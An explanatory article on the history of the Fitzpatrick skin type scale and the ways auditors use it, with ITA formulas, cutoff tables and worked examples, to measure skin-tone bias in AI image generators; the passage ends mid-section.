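# The Fitzpatrick skin type scale as a measure of bias in AI-generated faces

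## What is the Fitzpatrick scale, and how did it reach AI audits?

The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types, numbered I to VI, by how it burns and tans in sunlight. Thomas B. Fitzpatrick, an American dermatologist, devised it in the 1970s so that doctors could choose safe doses of ultraviolet light for people with psoriasis. Dermatologists still use it to judge sunburn risk and plan laser treatment. Many of them have also come to treat a Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) as a label for skin colour, and researchers who study bias in artificial intelligence adopted it in that sense.

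Some of those researchers study image generators, which are AI systems that make pictures from written prompts. A prompt such as "a portrait of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's age, sex or skin tone, so the generator fills them in from statistical patterns in its training images. One portrait is almost no evidence of those patterns, so auditors run the same prompts many times and measure who appears in the images. If 90 of 100 doctors are light-skinned, the auditors can compare that share with a reference, such as the share among real doctors.

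Auditors must assign every face to a category before they can count them. Skin tone, the visible colour of skin, is an attractive choice because it can be seen in the picture. Race is harder to assign because it is a social classification that depends on ancestry, self-identification and the country where the classifying is done, and a generated person has no ancestry or identity to report. According to *Racial Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type* (2020), an article in the dermatology journal *Cutis*, Fitzpatrick himself regarded race and ethnicity as political and cultural notions without a basis in science. Colour also varies a great deal within any racial group. *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021) points out that black skin ranges from light to very dark. A shortage of dark faces is therefore only indirect evidence of how many Black people the generator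 depicts.

### A question for psoriasis patients

Fitzpatrick needed a scale for a psoriasis treatment called PUVA, short for psoralen plus ultraviolet A (UVA). The patient swallows methoxsalen, a psoralen drug that makes skin react strongly to ultraviolet light, and then stands under UVA lamps. The dose must be strong enough to treat the psoriasis without burning the patient.

Hair and eye colour were a poor guide to the right dose of UVA. EyeWiki's *The Fitzpatrick Scale* recounts that patients who matched on those traits often tolerated different amounts. Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019), in *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment*, add that fair-skinned patients classified this way were suffering toxic reactions. Fitzpatrick, who then headed dermatology at Harvard Medical School, responded in 1975 by asking patients about their own experience of the sun.

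The question was how a patient's skin reacted to 45 to 60 minutes of noon sun in a Boston summer. Type I patients burned easily, peeled and stayed sore for several days, while type IV patients had no burn after 24 hours and a good tan after seven days. Types II and III lay in between. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, a review of research on skin colour, gives the same two checkpoints, redness at 24 hours and tan at seven days, but specifies the first unprotected exposure of early summer. The season matters because by August a tan already protects the skin, so the answer would partly reflect that tan rather than the skin's untanned response.

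An FST was thus a category based on a patient's recollection. Accounts differ on how much the definition still depended on appearance. According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, a review of instruments that measure skin pigment, the 1975 questionnaire took no account of skin colour. Sommers and colleagues describe the original type I as pale skin with blue eyes and fair hair, and type IV as light brown skin with brown eyes and brown hair. In both accounts, the scale covered only people whom Fitzpatrick classed as white, and reaction to sunlight determined the dose.

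PUVA worked well against psoriasis. *Oral methoxsalen photochemotherapy for the treatment of psoriasis* (Melski, Tanenbaum and colleagues, 1977), which Fitzpatrick co-wrote, reports on a trial of 1,308 patients. Excluding 169 who were still early in treatment, psoriasis cleared in 88% and failed to clear in 3%, and immediate side effects were uncommon and generally mild. Patients with lighter skin types did better on two sessions a week than on three, so skin type gave some indication of how a patient would respond. The results don't show how much the typing contributed to the overall success, since the drug and the schedule mattered too.

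A more direct test compares skin type with the minimal erythema dose, the smallest amount of ultraviolet energy that turns a person's skin visibly red. Sommers and colleagues cite two such comparisons, with conflicting results. Among 22 people of types II to IV, the dose rose linearly with type. Among 790 white students, other researchers found no significant correlation. The second group was far larger, which suggests that the questionnaire was a rough measure even for the people it was made for.

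### How types V and VI joined the scale

According to Sommers and colleagues, Fitzpatrick extended the scale in 1986 by adding type V for people with brown skin and type VI for people with black skin. In 1988 he published "The validity and practicality of sun-reactive skin types I through VI" in the *Archives of Dermatology*. Goon and colleagues cite this article for the decision to rely on tanning after outward colouring had proved misleading. By then dermatologists wanted to use the scale on all their patients, and types V and VI covered the majority of the world's population that the first four types had left out.

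*Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* explains that types I to IV depend on how the skin reacts to ultraviolet light, whereas doctors assign the newer types, V and VI, by ethnic origin or by constitutive pigmentation, the colour of skin that the sun has not darkened. Type V was for brown skin of Asian and Latin American origin, and type VI for dark skin of African origin. Anyone who now judges FST from a face is in effect applying to the whole scale the method that its makers used for types V and VI.

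The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sunscreen Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use* (1999), a US rule that the government has since suspended indefinitely, briefly defines all six skin types. The rule set out how manufacturers should recruit volunteers for sunscreen tests, and it allowed only types I, II and III. It defined each type by how the skin burns and tans in the first 30 to 45 minutes of sun after a winter without any, and the burning and tanning columns below follow those definitions.

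The colour words come from two other tables. The first is a 1987 table by Pathak, after whom the original system was also named, and Medical Algorithms' *Classification of Skin Types* reproduces it. The second comes from a 1996 paper on laser treatment of ageing skin, and HairFacts' *Fitzpatrick, 1996 (skin phototype classification)* reproduces it. The paper's lead author, R. E. Fitzpatrick of San Diego, is not the Fitzpatrick who invented the scale.

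| Type | Burning | Tanning | Colour word, 1987 | Colour word, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Always, easily | Never | White | White |
| II | Always, easily | Minimally | White | White |
| III | Moderately | Gradually | White | White |
| IV | Minimally | Always, and well | White | Medium brown |
| V | Rarely | Profusely | Brown | Dark brown |
| VI | Never | Deeply pigmented | Black | Black |

In 1987, type IV meant a white person who seldom burns, but in 1996 it meant a person with medium brown skin. *Modified Fitzpatrick Scale*, a more recent dermatology article, describes type IV as light brown and keeps types I to III white. The sunscreen rule adds to the confusion by putting "light brown" beside type III and "moderate brown" beside type IV. Those words directly follow the description of tanning, so they may refer to the colour of the tan, but a reader in a hurry could easily take them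 for the colour of the skin.

The last row describes the darkest skin as never burning. Goon and colleagues call this plainly untrue and blame the attitudes of European and North American dermatologists in the 1960s and 1970s.

### From sun reaction to skin colour

Medicine and anthropology already had scales for skin colour. The best known, von Luschan's chromatic scale, consisted of 36 coloured glass tiles that an observer held against the skin. Anthropologists and early twentieth-century race researchers used it widely, and that history left it in disrepute. Goon and colleagues print a table that matches the tiles to Fitzpatrick types, with tiles 0 to 6 for type I, 7 to 13 for type II, and so on in blocks of seven until type VI, which gets only tiles 35 and 36. Such regular blocks probably come from dividing up the tiles arithmetically rather than from measuring people. Still, the table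 shows how easily a category based on burning and tanning becomes a range of colours once someone matches it to a colour scale.

Other tables matched the types to ethnic groups. The 1996 laser paper put "Irish" beside type I, "Hispanic, Asian" beside type IV, "Middle Eastern" and "Native American" beside type V and "African" beside type VI. These labels fit real people badly. *Racial Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type* notes, for example, that Japanese women often describe themselves as type II.

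That article also reports a survey of how doctors use the scale. In early 2019 its investigators questioned dermatologists and trainees through a professors' mailing list and at a meeting of the Skin of Color Society, and analysed 140 replies. Asked when they would mention FST in a patient's notes, 31% said they would use it to describe race or ethnicity, 47% to describe baseline skin colour, and 22% to describe both. The percentages can't be generalised to all dermatologists, because 93% of respondents worked mainly at academic institutions and the way the survey was distributed makes it impossible to calculate a response rate. They do suggest that the scale's second meaning was in common use among people who teach dermatology.

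Doctors probably began using the Fitzpatrick scale to record skin colour because it was short and familiar, and no other system had caught on. *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color* (2026), also in *Cutis*, gives much the same explanation for why the habit persists, and recommends keeping the scale for its original purpose, estimating how skin responds to ultraviolet light.

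The habit spread to medical device testing. Dark skin absorbs more light than pale skin, which can affect any instrument that shines light through the body. Researchers have used FST to describe the participants in several studies of pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through a finger, and in a study that supported US approval of another optical device. In the melanometry review that lists these uses, "perceived" Fitzpatrick type means a type that an observer judged by eye. Some observers have used colour charts, but the field has never agreed on a palette for the six types or on their positions in a standard colour space, so two observers can use the same numeral for different colours. Scales made for visible colour, such as the ten-swatch Monk Skin Tone scale, do have defined colours.

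### From photographs to generated faces

The scale's best-known use in AI research is in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the programs worked better for some people than for others, and that a single overall accuracy figure hid the difference. To check, they grouped the test photographs by a visible trait, skin type, using what they called the "dermatologist approved" Fitzpatrick classification. Dermatologists had approved the scale, but its original purpose was to set the dose of ultraviolet light from a treatment lamp.

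Existing photo collections were of little use for this purpose because most of the people in them had lighter skin. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Press kit* for the project. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from photographs of members of national parliaments, and balanced it by gender and skin type. A board-certified surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive skin-type labels for *Gender Shades*. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, and ran the photographs through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

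The programs misclassified darker-skinned women most often, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Putting some faces on the wrong side of the line between types III and IV could hardly account for a gap of more than thirty percentage points, so a coarse division into lighter and darker was enough for this purpose. The result gave later auditors a strong precedent for using the scale.

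It also set a precedent for how to assign a type. The dermatologist judged each parliamentarian's type from a photograph, although the parliamentarians were real people who could in principle have been asked how their skin burns. The 1975 method had relied entirely on the patient's answer to that question, which the new procedure did not use.

Researchers also use the Fitzpatrick scale to test software that diagnoses skin disease. A program trained mostly on pictures of light skin may miss the same disease on dark skin, where signs such as redness are harder to see. To check for this, researchers label clinical photographs by Fitzpatrick type and compare the program's accuracy across types. Although the scale came from dermatology, the labels used in these tests are still estimates of skin tone from a picture.

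When image generators reached the general public in 2022, auditors who wanted to know whose faces they produced could use the familiar Fitzpatrick types. Generated faces are labelled the same way as photographs, by looking at the picture and picking a type. But a generated face has no real skin that could burn or tan, so it has no true FST, in the original sense, against which anyone could check the label. The labels are also used differently. *Gender Shades* used them to divide faces into groups and compare error rates between the groups. An audit of a generator reports how many faces fall into each type, so if the people or programs doing the labelling systematically place medium brown faces in type III instead of type IV, each of those errors lowers the measured share of darker people.

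## How is a generated face assigned a Fitzpatrick type?

Some auditors have people or a trained program classify each picture by type. Others measure the colour of the face, usually in five steps. Software finds the face, masks out the eyes, lips and hair, corrects any colour cast, reduces the remaining skin to one colour, and converts that colour into a type from I to VI. Auditors can carry out each step in more than one way, and their choice can move a face into a neighbouring type.

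*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) describes the whole sequence in unusual detail. Balestri gave four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each generator ran each prompt 400 times, for a total of 3,200 images.

### Finding the skin

Balestri located the faces with RetinaFace, a face detector, which found a face in every image. If an image contained several people, Balestri used only the largest face. The software then rotated each face to a standard position so that later steps would sample the same parts of every face.

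Balestri next separated skin from everything else using MediaPipe Face Mesh, a Google program that places 468 landmarks on a face. Balestri drew an outline around the landmarks on the cheeks, jaw and nose to make a rough mask, then cut out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. The landmarks stop short of the hairline, so Balestri extended the mask up the forehead and tapered it to keep hair out.

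Another way to find skin is by its colour. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2021) did this for 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, many of which show no face. An image file stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. To count as skin, a pixel had to meet several criteria, including a red value above 95 and higher than its green and blue values. This rule takes little computation, but very dark skin and skin in deep shadow can have red values below 95. An auditor who used it on generated faces could therefore lose some of the pixels that matter most for types V and VI.

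Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, describe a shorter procedure. They generated portraits of people in 30 occupations, cropped each picture to the face with RetinaFace, and passed the crop to *derm_ita*, a free software library on PyPI. They don't describe a separate step to remove eyes, lips or hair. The library was made for close-up pictures of skin lesions, and it can measure the whole picture, patches along the edges, random patches, or everything except the centre, where the lesion usually is. On a cropped face, much of the skin an auditor wants to measure is in the centre, and the edges often contain hair or background. Nizam and Davis don't specify which option they used.

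### Reducing a face to one colour

Equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large. Auditors therefore convert the pixels to CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination established in 1976 to correspond to human vision. CIELAB describes a colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* axis runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the b* axis from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

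The distance between two colours in this space is their colour difference, or Delta E. In its simplest form, it is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in L*, a* and b*. According to *A colorimetric comparison of sunless with natural skin tan* (Amano, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), a Delta E of 1 is just noticeable under controlled viewing conditions.

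Clinical researchers can get these numbers by measuring the skin directly. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of British patients, took four readings from the back of each patient's hand with a spectrophotometer, which measures reflected light under controlled conditions. An auditor of generated faces has only the pixels, whose colour depends on both the skin and the lighting depicted in the image.

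Even a well-masked face contains thousands of colours. The simplest way to reduce them to one is to average them, as Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) did for 5,100 images from the generator Stable Diffusion. Bloomberg then assigned each average colour to one of the six Fitzpatrick types. An average is easy to understand, but highlights lighten it and shadows darken it. If a face is lit from one side, its average colour may not appear anywhere on the skin.

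*SREDS* (2021), a paper on measuring skin colour in face images, measures only the forehead and the two cheeks. It computes a skin-tone value for every pixel in these regions, finds the most common value in each region and averages the three. A small patch of glare on the forehead has little effect because it doesn't change the most common value.

Balestri used k-means clustering to sort the pixels into four groups of similar colour. Starting with the largest group, the program added groups until they held at least 36% of the masked pixels. It then averaged the central colours of those groups, giving more weight to the larger ones. The two largest of four groups always hold at least half of the pixels, so the final colour comes from one or two groups. This keeps out small highlights and dark creases, but if most of the face is in shadow, the largest group may consist of shadowed pixels.

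*True to Tone?* (Schneider, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that sorts the pixels into five groups and averages the three lightest, in effect treating the darkest pixels as shadow. On a face mostly in shadow, this would tend to give a lighter colour than Balestri's method, even with the same mask.

*Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) cites a comparison of four methods for estimating skin colour from magnified pictures of skin. The methods gave substantially different results. The pictures weren't of faces, but the methods also had to derive one skin colour from many pixels.

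### From colour to type with an angle

The most common objective measure of skin tone in AI research is the individual typology angle (ITA), according to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023). The formula uses lightness and yellowness:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

On a graph with b* along the bottom and L* up the side, the ITA is the angle of a line drawn from the point L* = 50, b* = 0 to the colour of the skin. Lighter skin has a higher angle. For skin with L* above 50, more yellow lowers the angle. Redness has no direct effect, because a* isn't in the formula.

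Auditors then divide the range of angles into six classes. Under the usual cutoffs, an ITA above 55 degrees counts as type I, 41 to 55 as type II, 28 to 41 as type III, 10 to 28 as type IV, −30 to 10 as type V, and below −30 as type VI.

According to Amano and colleagues, Chardon and colleagues introduced the individual typology angle in 1991, in a study of suntanning based on 278 white volunteers. They divided skin into five classes, from "very light" to "brown", with boundaries at 55, 41, 28 and 10 degrees. A later version added a class for dark skin below −30 degrees. These boundaries weren't set to define Fitzpatrick types. The upper four, like Fitzpatrick's first four types, came from research on white people.

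*Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* presents the six ITA classes as an alternative to Fitzpatrick's system and gives evidence that the two don't match. African people in France and the United States classed as Fitzpatrick type VI had measured skin colours from "intermediate" to "dark", whereas nearly all of them would have been "dark" if the systems matched. Asian people classed as type V ranged from "light" to "dark".

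The individual typology angle (ITA) and the Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) became linked partly through the melanin index, an instrument's estimate of how much pigment the skin contains. *Fitzpatrick skin type, individual typology angle, and melanin index*, by Wilkes, Wright and colleagues, compared the ITA with this index in an African population and noted that doctors often use the index to assign an FST. *Diversity in Faces* (2019), which computed ITAs for face photographs, cited a high correlation between the ITA and the melanin index to suggest that the ITA might be a practical method where no dermatologist was available. The correlation is a reasonable argument for using the ITA to measure pigment, but a weaker one for using it to assign Fitzpatrick types, because two measures of pigment can agree closely while both poorly predict how a person burns and tans.

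Other researchers gave the ITA classes Fitzpatrick's numerals. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021), for example, lists the classes from "very light" as skin type I to "dark" as skin type VI. *Individual Typology Angle and Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes are Not Equivalent in Photodermatology* (2022) notes that some studies had treated the two systems as synonymous because both have six categories. It found that the categories correlated poorly and concluded that researchers can't use them interchangeably.

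Researchers do not all use the same cutoffs. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) used a five-class version in which all skin at or below 10 degrees is "dark", and split each of the three middle classes in half to make eight. Groh and colleagues adapted this scheme to the Fitzpatrick numerals by assigning the lighter half of "tanned" to type IV, the darker half to type V, and all "dark" skin to type VI. They also chose a second set of cutoffs to minimise disagreement with the Fitzpatrick labels that human annotators had given to their clinical photographs.

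| Type | Usual name of the ITA class | Usual cuts | Groh and colleagues, adapted cuts | Groh and colleagues, cuts fitted to human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Very light | Above 55° | Above 55° | Above 40° |
| II | Light | 41° to 55° | 41° to 55° | 23° to 40° |
| III | Intermediate | 28° to 41° | 28° to 41° | 12° to 23° |
| IV | Tan | 10° to 28° | 19° to 28° | 0° to 12° |
| V | Brown | −30° to 10° | 10° to 19° | −25° to 0° |
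| VI | Dark | Below −30° | 10° or below | −25° or below |

A face with an ITA of 5 degrees is type V under the usual cuts, type VI under the adapted cuts and type IV under the fitted cuts. All three tables are in the derm_ita library, where the adapted cuts are labeled "Fitzpatrick ranges". Nizam and Davis don't say which table they used. This matters most for the darker types, where the tables differ most. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* makes the general point that such boundaries bring some subjectivity back into a measure adopted for its objectivity.

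### A worked example

Suppose the representative colour of a generated face has L* = 62 and b* = 18. Subtracting 50 from L* and dividing by b* gives 12/18, or 0.667. The arctangent of 0.667 is 33.7 degrees, so the face is type III under the usual cutoffs.

If the generator had drawn the same face a little darker and in warmer light, with L* = 60 and b* = 24, the fraction would be 10/24, or 0.417, and the angle would fall to 22.6 degrees, which is type IV. Most of the change comes from the extra yellow. Changing only b* would have given an ITA of 26.6 degrees, still type IV, while changing only L* would have given 29.1 degrees and kept the face in type III.

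If redness stays the same, the Delta E between the two versions is 6.3, which is visible but not large for human skin. Amano and colleagues compared the inner forearms of 60 white people with their outer forearms, which get more sun, and found an average Delta E of 6.0. A change of about that size can therefore move a face from type III to type IV. Bloomberg's audit counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so the same change would move the face from the lighter group to the darker one.

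The two versions would be types II and III under the thresholds that Groh and colleagues fitted to human labels, so both would count as lighter.

Anyone repeating this calculation should check the brackets, because *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* prints the formula with the division outside the arctangent. Entered that way, the formula would give the first version of the face 4.7 degrees, which is type V, instead of 33.7.

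### From colour to type with swatches

An auditor can also compare the colour of the face with six swatches, one for each type, and choose the nearest. Balestri did this for the Fitzpatrick scale and for the Monk and PERLA scales of visible skin tone. This method uses all three CIELAB numbers, including the one for redness, which the ITA leaves out.

The weakness of using colour swatches to assign Fitzpatrick types is that there seem to be no official ones. StatPearls, a medical reference work, records Fitzpatrick's questions about sunburn pain and tanning, which don't specify any colours. Published charts give each type a colour, but they follow no agreed palette. Balestri prints six reference colours, from pale white for type I to dark brown or black for type VI, and gives no source for them.

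The choice of palette can change how many faces are assigned to each type, even if the generator stays the same, because the boundary between two types lies halfway between their swatches. Suppose one palette puts type III at L* = 66 and type IV at L* = 56, with the other two color coordinates equal. The boundary is then at 61, and a face with L* = 62 is type III. If another palette has a lighter swatch for type IV, at L* = 60, the boundary moves up to 63 and the same face becomes type IV.

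The assigned type can also depend on how colour distance is calculated, and Balestri's paper describes this in two different ways. Balestri first describes the matching as using Euclidean distance, the straight-line Delta E explained above, but writes in the implementation notes that all colour distances, including those to the swatches, used CIEDE2000. This later Delta E formula corrects for places where straight-line distances in CIELAB match human perception badly. The implementation notes are more specific but don't explain the discrepancy. Balestri has made the code public, so other researchers can check which formula it uses.

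Both formulas will assign the same type to a face that is close to one swatch and far from the rest, but they can assign different types to a face near the boundary between two types. At the moderate colourfulness typical of skin, CIEDE2000 roughly halves differences in colourfulness and reduces differences in lightness much less. A face that matches one swatch in lightness and another in colourfulness could therefore get a different type from each formula.

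### Lighting, make-up and colour correction

Warm light adds yellow and red to the skin. The extra yellow lowers the ITA of light and medium skin, as in the worked example, but raises the ITA of dark skin. A face with L* = 40 and b* = 15 has an ITA of −33.7 degrees, which is type VI. If warm light raises b* to 20 and leaves L* unchanged, the ITA rises to −26.6 degrees and the face becomes type V. Golden evening light can thus shift the measurements of both light and dark faces towards the middle of the scale.

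Stylised colour also causes errors. In a black-and-white portrait, b* is zero, so the formula has no valid answer. If rounding leaves b* slightly above zero, faces with L* well above 50 are classified as type I and those with L* well below 50 as type VI. Strong blue light can make b* negative. With the ordinary arctangent, a light face with L* = 62 and b* = −2 would get an ITA of about −81 degrees and be classified as type VI. Balestri tried to limit such cases by asking for photorealistic images, but these can still have cinematic lighting and colour.

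Make-up changes the colour of the skin itself. Balestri found that the women in the generated images often had blush, contouring or other warm-toned make-up on their cheeks. The mask excluded their lips and eyes but not their cheeks. Blush can affect swatch matching directly through a*, but it affects the ITA only if it also changes lightness or yellowness. Balestri suggests that make-up may partly explain why the women in the sample measured darker than the men, and acknowledges that colour correction can't remove it.

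To reduce the effect of lighting, Balestri first adjusted the picture's contrast using contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation, which spreads out the lightness values within each small area and limits how strong the change can be. Balestri then blended the adjusted picture equally with the original. Equalisation is suitable if uneven lightness comes mostly from the lighting. But it can also lighten a uniformly dark area or darken a uniformly light one, which changes the L* value that largely determines the type.

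Balestri next corrected the colour cast by leaving out the face, taking the brightest pixels of the background as white, and adjusting the red, green and blue values of the whole image to match. A common alternative assumes that the average colour of a picture should be grey, which fails for a close portrait because warm-coloured skin fills much of the frame. Balestri's method works if something in the background is white or grey and the same light falls on the face. If the brightest thing behind the person is a cream wall, the correction treats the wall's colour as the colour of the light and removes too much yellow from the skin. In the worked example, lowering b* from 24 to 18 would be enough to return the face to type III.

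According to Balestri, faces measure darker without this correction, which hides some of the dominance of light skin. This would be expected if warm lighting was common and most faces were light. But the paper's evidence for the correction is a visual check, in which most images looked more consistent and still natural. A stronger test would use pictures of known skin colours under known lights.

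Schneider and colleagues tested a more ambitious correction in a study of how to copy skin tone from a photograph to a virtual human. They used TRUST, a trained model that estimates the lighting from the whole scene and uses it to estimate the skin's albedo, meaning its colour apart from the light that falls on it. The model uses the whole scene because a medium brown patch could be dark skin in bright light or lighter skin in dim light, and the face alone may not show which. For a generated image, this method assumes that the generator lit the face and its surroundings consistently, which it may not have done.

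A spectrophotometer could show whether a lighting correction had worked on a real person. A generated person has no skin to measure, so the corrected colour is an estimate of how they would look in neutral light if they existed. Krishnapriya (2022), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, uses the term "apparent skin tone" because only apparent tone can be measured from an image. An auditor may prefer the uncorrected colour when studying what viewers see, but has more reason to correct for lighting when studying what kinds of people the generator depicts. The two approaches can give different counts from the same images even when both are applied correctly.

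### Human raters

People can correct for some of the lighting by eye, and a viewer who sees an orange lamp in a picture will usually allow for its effect on the face. *Gender Shades* relied on a dermatologist for its definitive labels, but larger projects often hire annotators. According to *The CHROMA FIT Dataset* (Pangelinan, 2024), many of the reviewers who manually assigned Fitzpatrick types to face datasets had no specialised training in classifying skin tone.

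Groh and colleagues used annotators from the company Scale AI. Two to five people labelled each photograph, depending on how well they agreed and how accurate each had been before. The company measured accuracy by comparing the annotators' answers with a dermatologist's labels for 312 images. The process took 72,277 annotations. The team marked 565 photographs as unknown because the annotators couldn't reasonably identify a skin type, whereas a formula has no "unknown" option unless someone adds one.

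Raters may also use features other than skin. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), a study of face datasets, compared annotators' Fitzpatrick labels with the types expected from each face's ITA. Annotators had labelled some people with very light skin as type II because of their dark hair and eyes, although their measured skin colour was typical of type I. This practice is closer to early descriptions of the Fitzpatrick types, which included hair and eye colour, but it is a poor way to measure skin tone. Annotators who work this way could give the same pale face a different type if a generator changed its hair from blonde to brown.

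In another case, annotators chose type VI for a person whose ITA suggested type V. The study tentatively attributes this difference to a bright photograph. The annotators may have judged the person's skin type correctly, even if the ITA was accurate for the lighter skin color in the image.

### Classifiers and vision-language models

A classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled by type. It adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels as closely as possible, and then assigns a type to new pictures. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, needs no special training for the task. An auditor can show it a face and ask which of the six types fits best.

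Both are much faster than human raters, and a fixed classifier gives the same answer every time for the same image. That makes an audit easier to repeat, but the answer can still be wrong. If the annotators who labelled the training pictures used hair colour to separate type I from type II, the classifier will probably learn to do so too. A classifier trained on photographs may also learn patterns that come from real cameras and don't apply to generated images.

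*TrueSkin* (2025) tested both approaches on a dataset of 7,299 images in six skin-tone classes, taken under varied lighting and from different angles. A classifier trained on the dataset was more than 20% more accurate than conventional methods and large multimodal models, which include vision-language models. The multimodal models tended to mistake medium skin tones for lighter ones. An auditor using such a model would count some medium-toned faces as light and overstate how strongly the generator favours light skin.

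## What have audits with the scale found, and what did they compare against?

Auditors assign each face a skin type, then count the faces of each type. Most published audits have found that image generators tend to draw light-skinned people for neutral prompts and prestigious jobs, and darker-skinned people more often for poorly paid jobs and crime. The size of the imbalance differs widely between generators.

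Auditors judge bias by comparing the skin types in generated images with a reference distribution, the shares they expected to find. If 30% of the nurses in a generator's images have types IV to VI, that could be too few, too many or about right, depending on the reference. Some auditors have taken theirs from US figures on race, some from a survey of skin tone, and some have simply declared a target, so the same images can match one reference and fall far short of another.

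### Jobs and prisons in Stable Diffusion

Bloomberg's 2023 audit tested an early version of Stable Diffusion, so it is now mostly of historical interest. The reporters generated 300 images for each of 17 keywords: seven high-paying jobs, seven low-paying jobs, and "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". They counted types IV to VI as darker skin.

Lighter-skinned people dominated the images of every high-paying job. Darker-skinned people made up 70% of the fast-food workers, 68% of the social workers and more than 80% of the inmates. With 300 images per keyword, chance would usually change these percentages by no more than about five points, so the sample size wasn't a serious weakness.

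Bloomberg compared the images with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on the race of workers in each occupation. According to these figures, 70% of fast-food workers and 65% of social workers are White. So are more than 80% of chief executives and lawyers, and for those two occupations the generator came fairly close, with lighter-skinned people in over 80% of the images. Bloomberg justified using US figures on the grounds that much of the internet material used for training comes from the United States. That is a good reason to expect American-looking output, but it doesn't settle whether American shares are the right standard for a user in Lagos or Jakarta who types the same prompt.

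Bloomberg acknowledged that skin tone doesn't equate to race, but this mismatch is unlikely to explain its finding for fast-food workers. Workers who aren't White make up 30% of the workforce. Even if all of them have darker skin, the true share of darker skin could reach 70% only if another 40% of the workforce were White people with types IV to VI, which is four out of every seven White workers. Some White workers do have such skin, partly because the Bureau records Hispanic ethnicity separately from race and counts most Hispanic workers as White, but four in seven is implausible. The apparent match for chief executives is much weaker evidence, because the mismatch between race and skin tone could easily hide a difference of ten percentage points.

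For prisoners, Bloomberg compared the share of darker-skinned inmates in the generated images with Federal Bureau of Prisons figures, in which people of colour are less than half of prisoners. The generator drew about five darker-skinned inmates for each lighter-skinned one, and Bloomberg suggested that this might reflect the rate at which states imprison Black Americans, which is nearly five times the rate for White Americans. But a group's share of prisoners depends on its size as well as its imprisonment rate. If one group is a fifth the size of another and states imprison its members at five times the rate, the prisons hold equal numbers from each group, so a ratio of five to one in the images would still be a large exaggeration.

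### Skin conditions and the US census

In a study published in a European dermatology journal in July 2025, Lucie Joerg of Albany Medical College and colleagues audited AI-generated pictures of skin disease. ConsultantLive's *Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Limited Diversity Observed in AI-Generated Dermatologic Images* gives the design and main results. In June and July 2024, the team asked four generators for photos of people with 20 common skin conditions and collected 4,000 images. Two raters independently judged each person's Fitzpatrick type.

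Only 10.2% of the images showed darker skin. The share was 38.1% for Adobe Firefly, 8.7% for Stable Diffusion, 6.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 3.9% for Midjourney. These four shares average 14.2%, not 10.2%, so the generators probably contributed unequal numbers of images.

Joerg and colleagues compared each generator's output with US census figures using a chi-square test, which checks whether counts differ from the expected ones by more than chance would normally produce. Firefly's output did not differ significantly from the census figures (chi-square = 0.320, P = 0.572), but the output of the other three generators did. The census records race, not skin tone, so the team needed a way to convert race into an expected share of darker skin.

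The test result shows roughly what they expected. With two categories, lighter and darker, the statistic is

χ² = n(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

where n is the number of images, p the observed darker share and q the expected one. With p = 0.381, χ² = 0.320 and anywhere from 500 to 1,000 images, q must be between about 37% and 39%. In the 2020 census, about 38% of Americans gave an answer other than White alone. The team therefore seems to have expected everyone in that group to have darker skin and everyone else to have lighter skin.

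This would count light-skinned East Asian Americans as darker, and brown-skinned Hispanic Americans as lighter if they report their race as White. The two errors might partly cancel out, but the census doesn't measure skin tone, so it can't be used to check. ConsultantLive also describes the darker group as types above IV, which taken literally means only types V and VI. An expected share of 38% looks far too high for those two types.

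Despite their range of skin tones, Firefly's images would have been almost useless for teaching diagnosis, another weakness that counting skin types can't reveal. Two dermatology residents examined a random subset of 200 images without knowing which disease each was supposed to show. They recognised the intended disease in 0.94% of Firefly's images, compared with 12.2% to 22.5% for the other generators.

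### A survey that recorded skin tone

A better reference would record real people's skin tone on the same scale the auditor uses for the images. O'Malley, Veenhuizen and Ahmed (2024) used such a reference in *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery*. The researchers, at the University of St Andrews, asked DALL-E 3 and Midjourney for 100 photographs of psoriasis each. Three of them rated every image on the Massey-Martin scale, and they took the median rating. Sociologists made the scale, a chart of ten skin colours from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), for a survey of immigrants.

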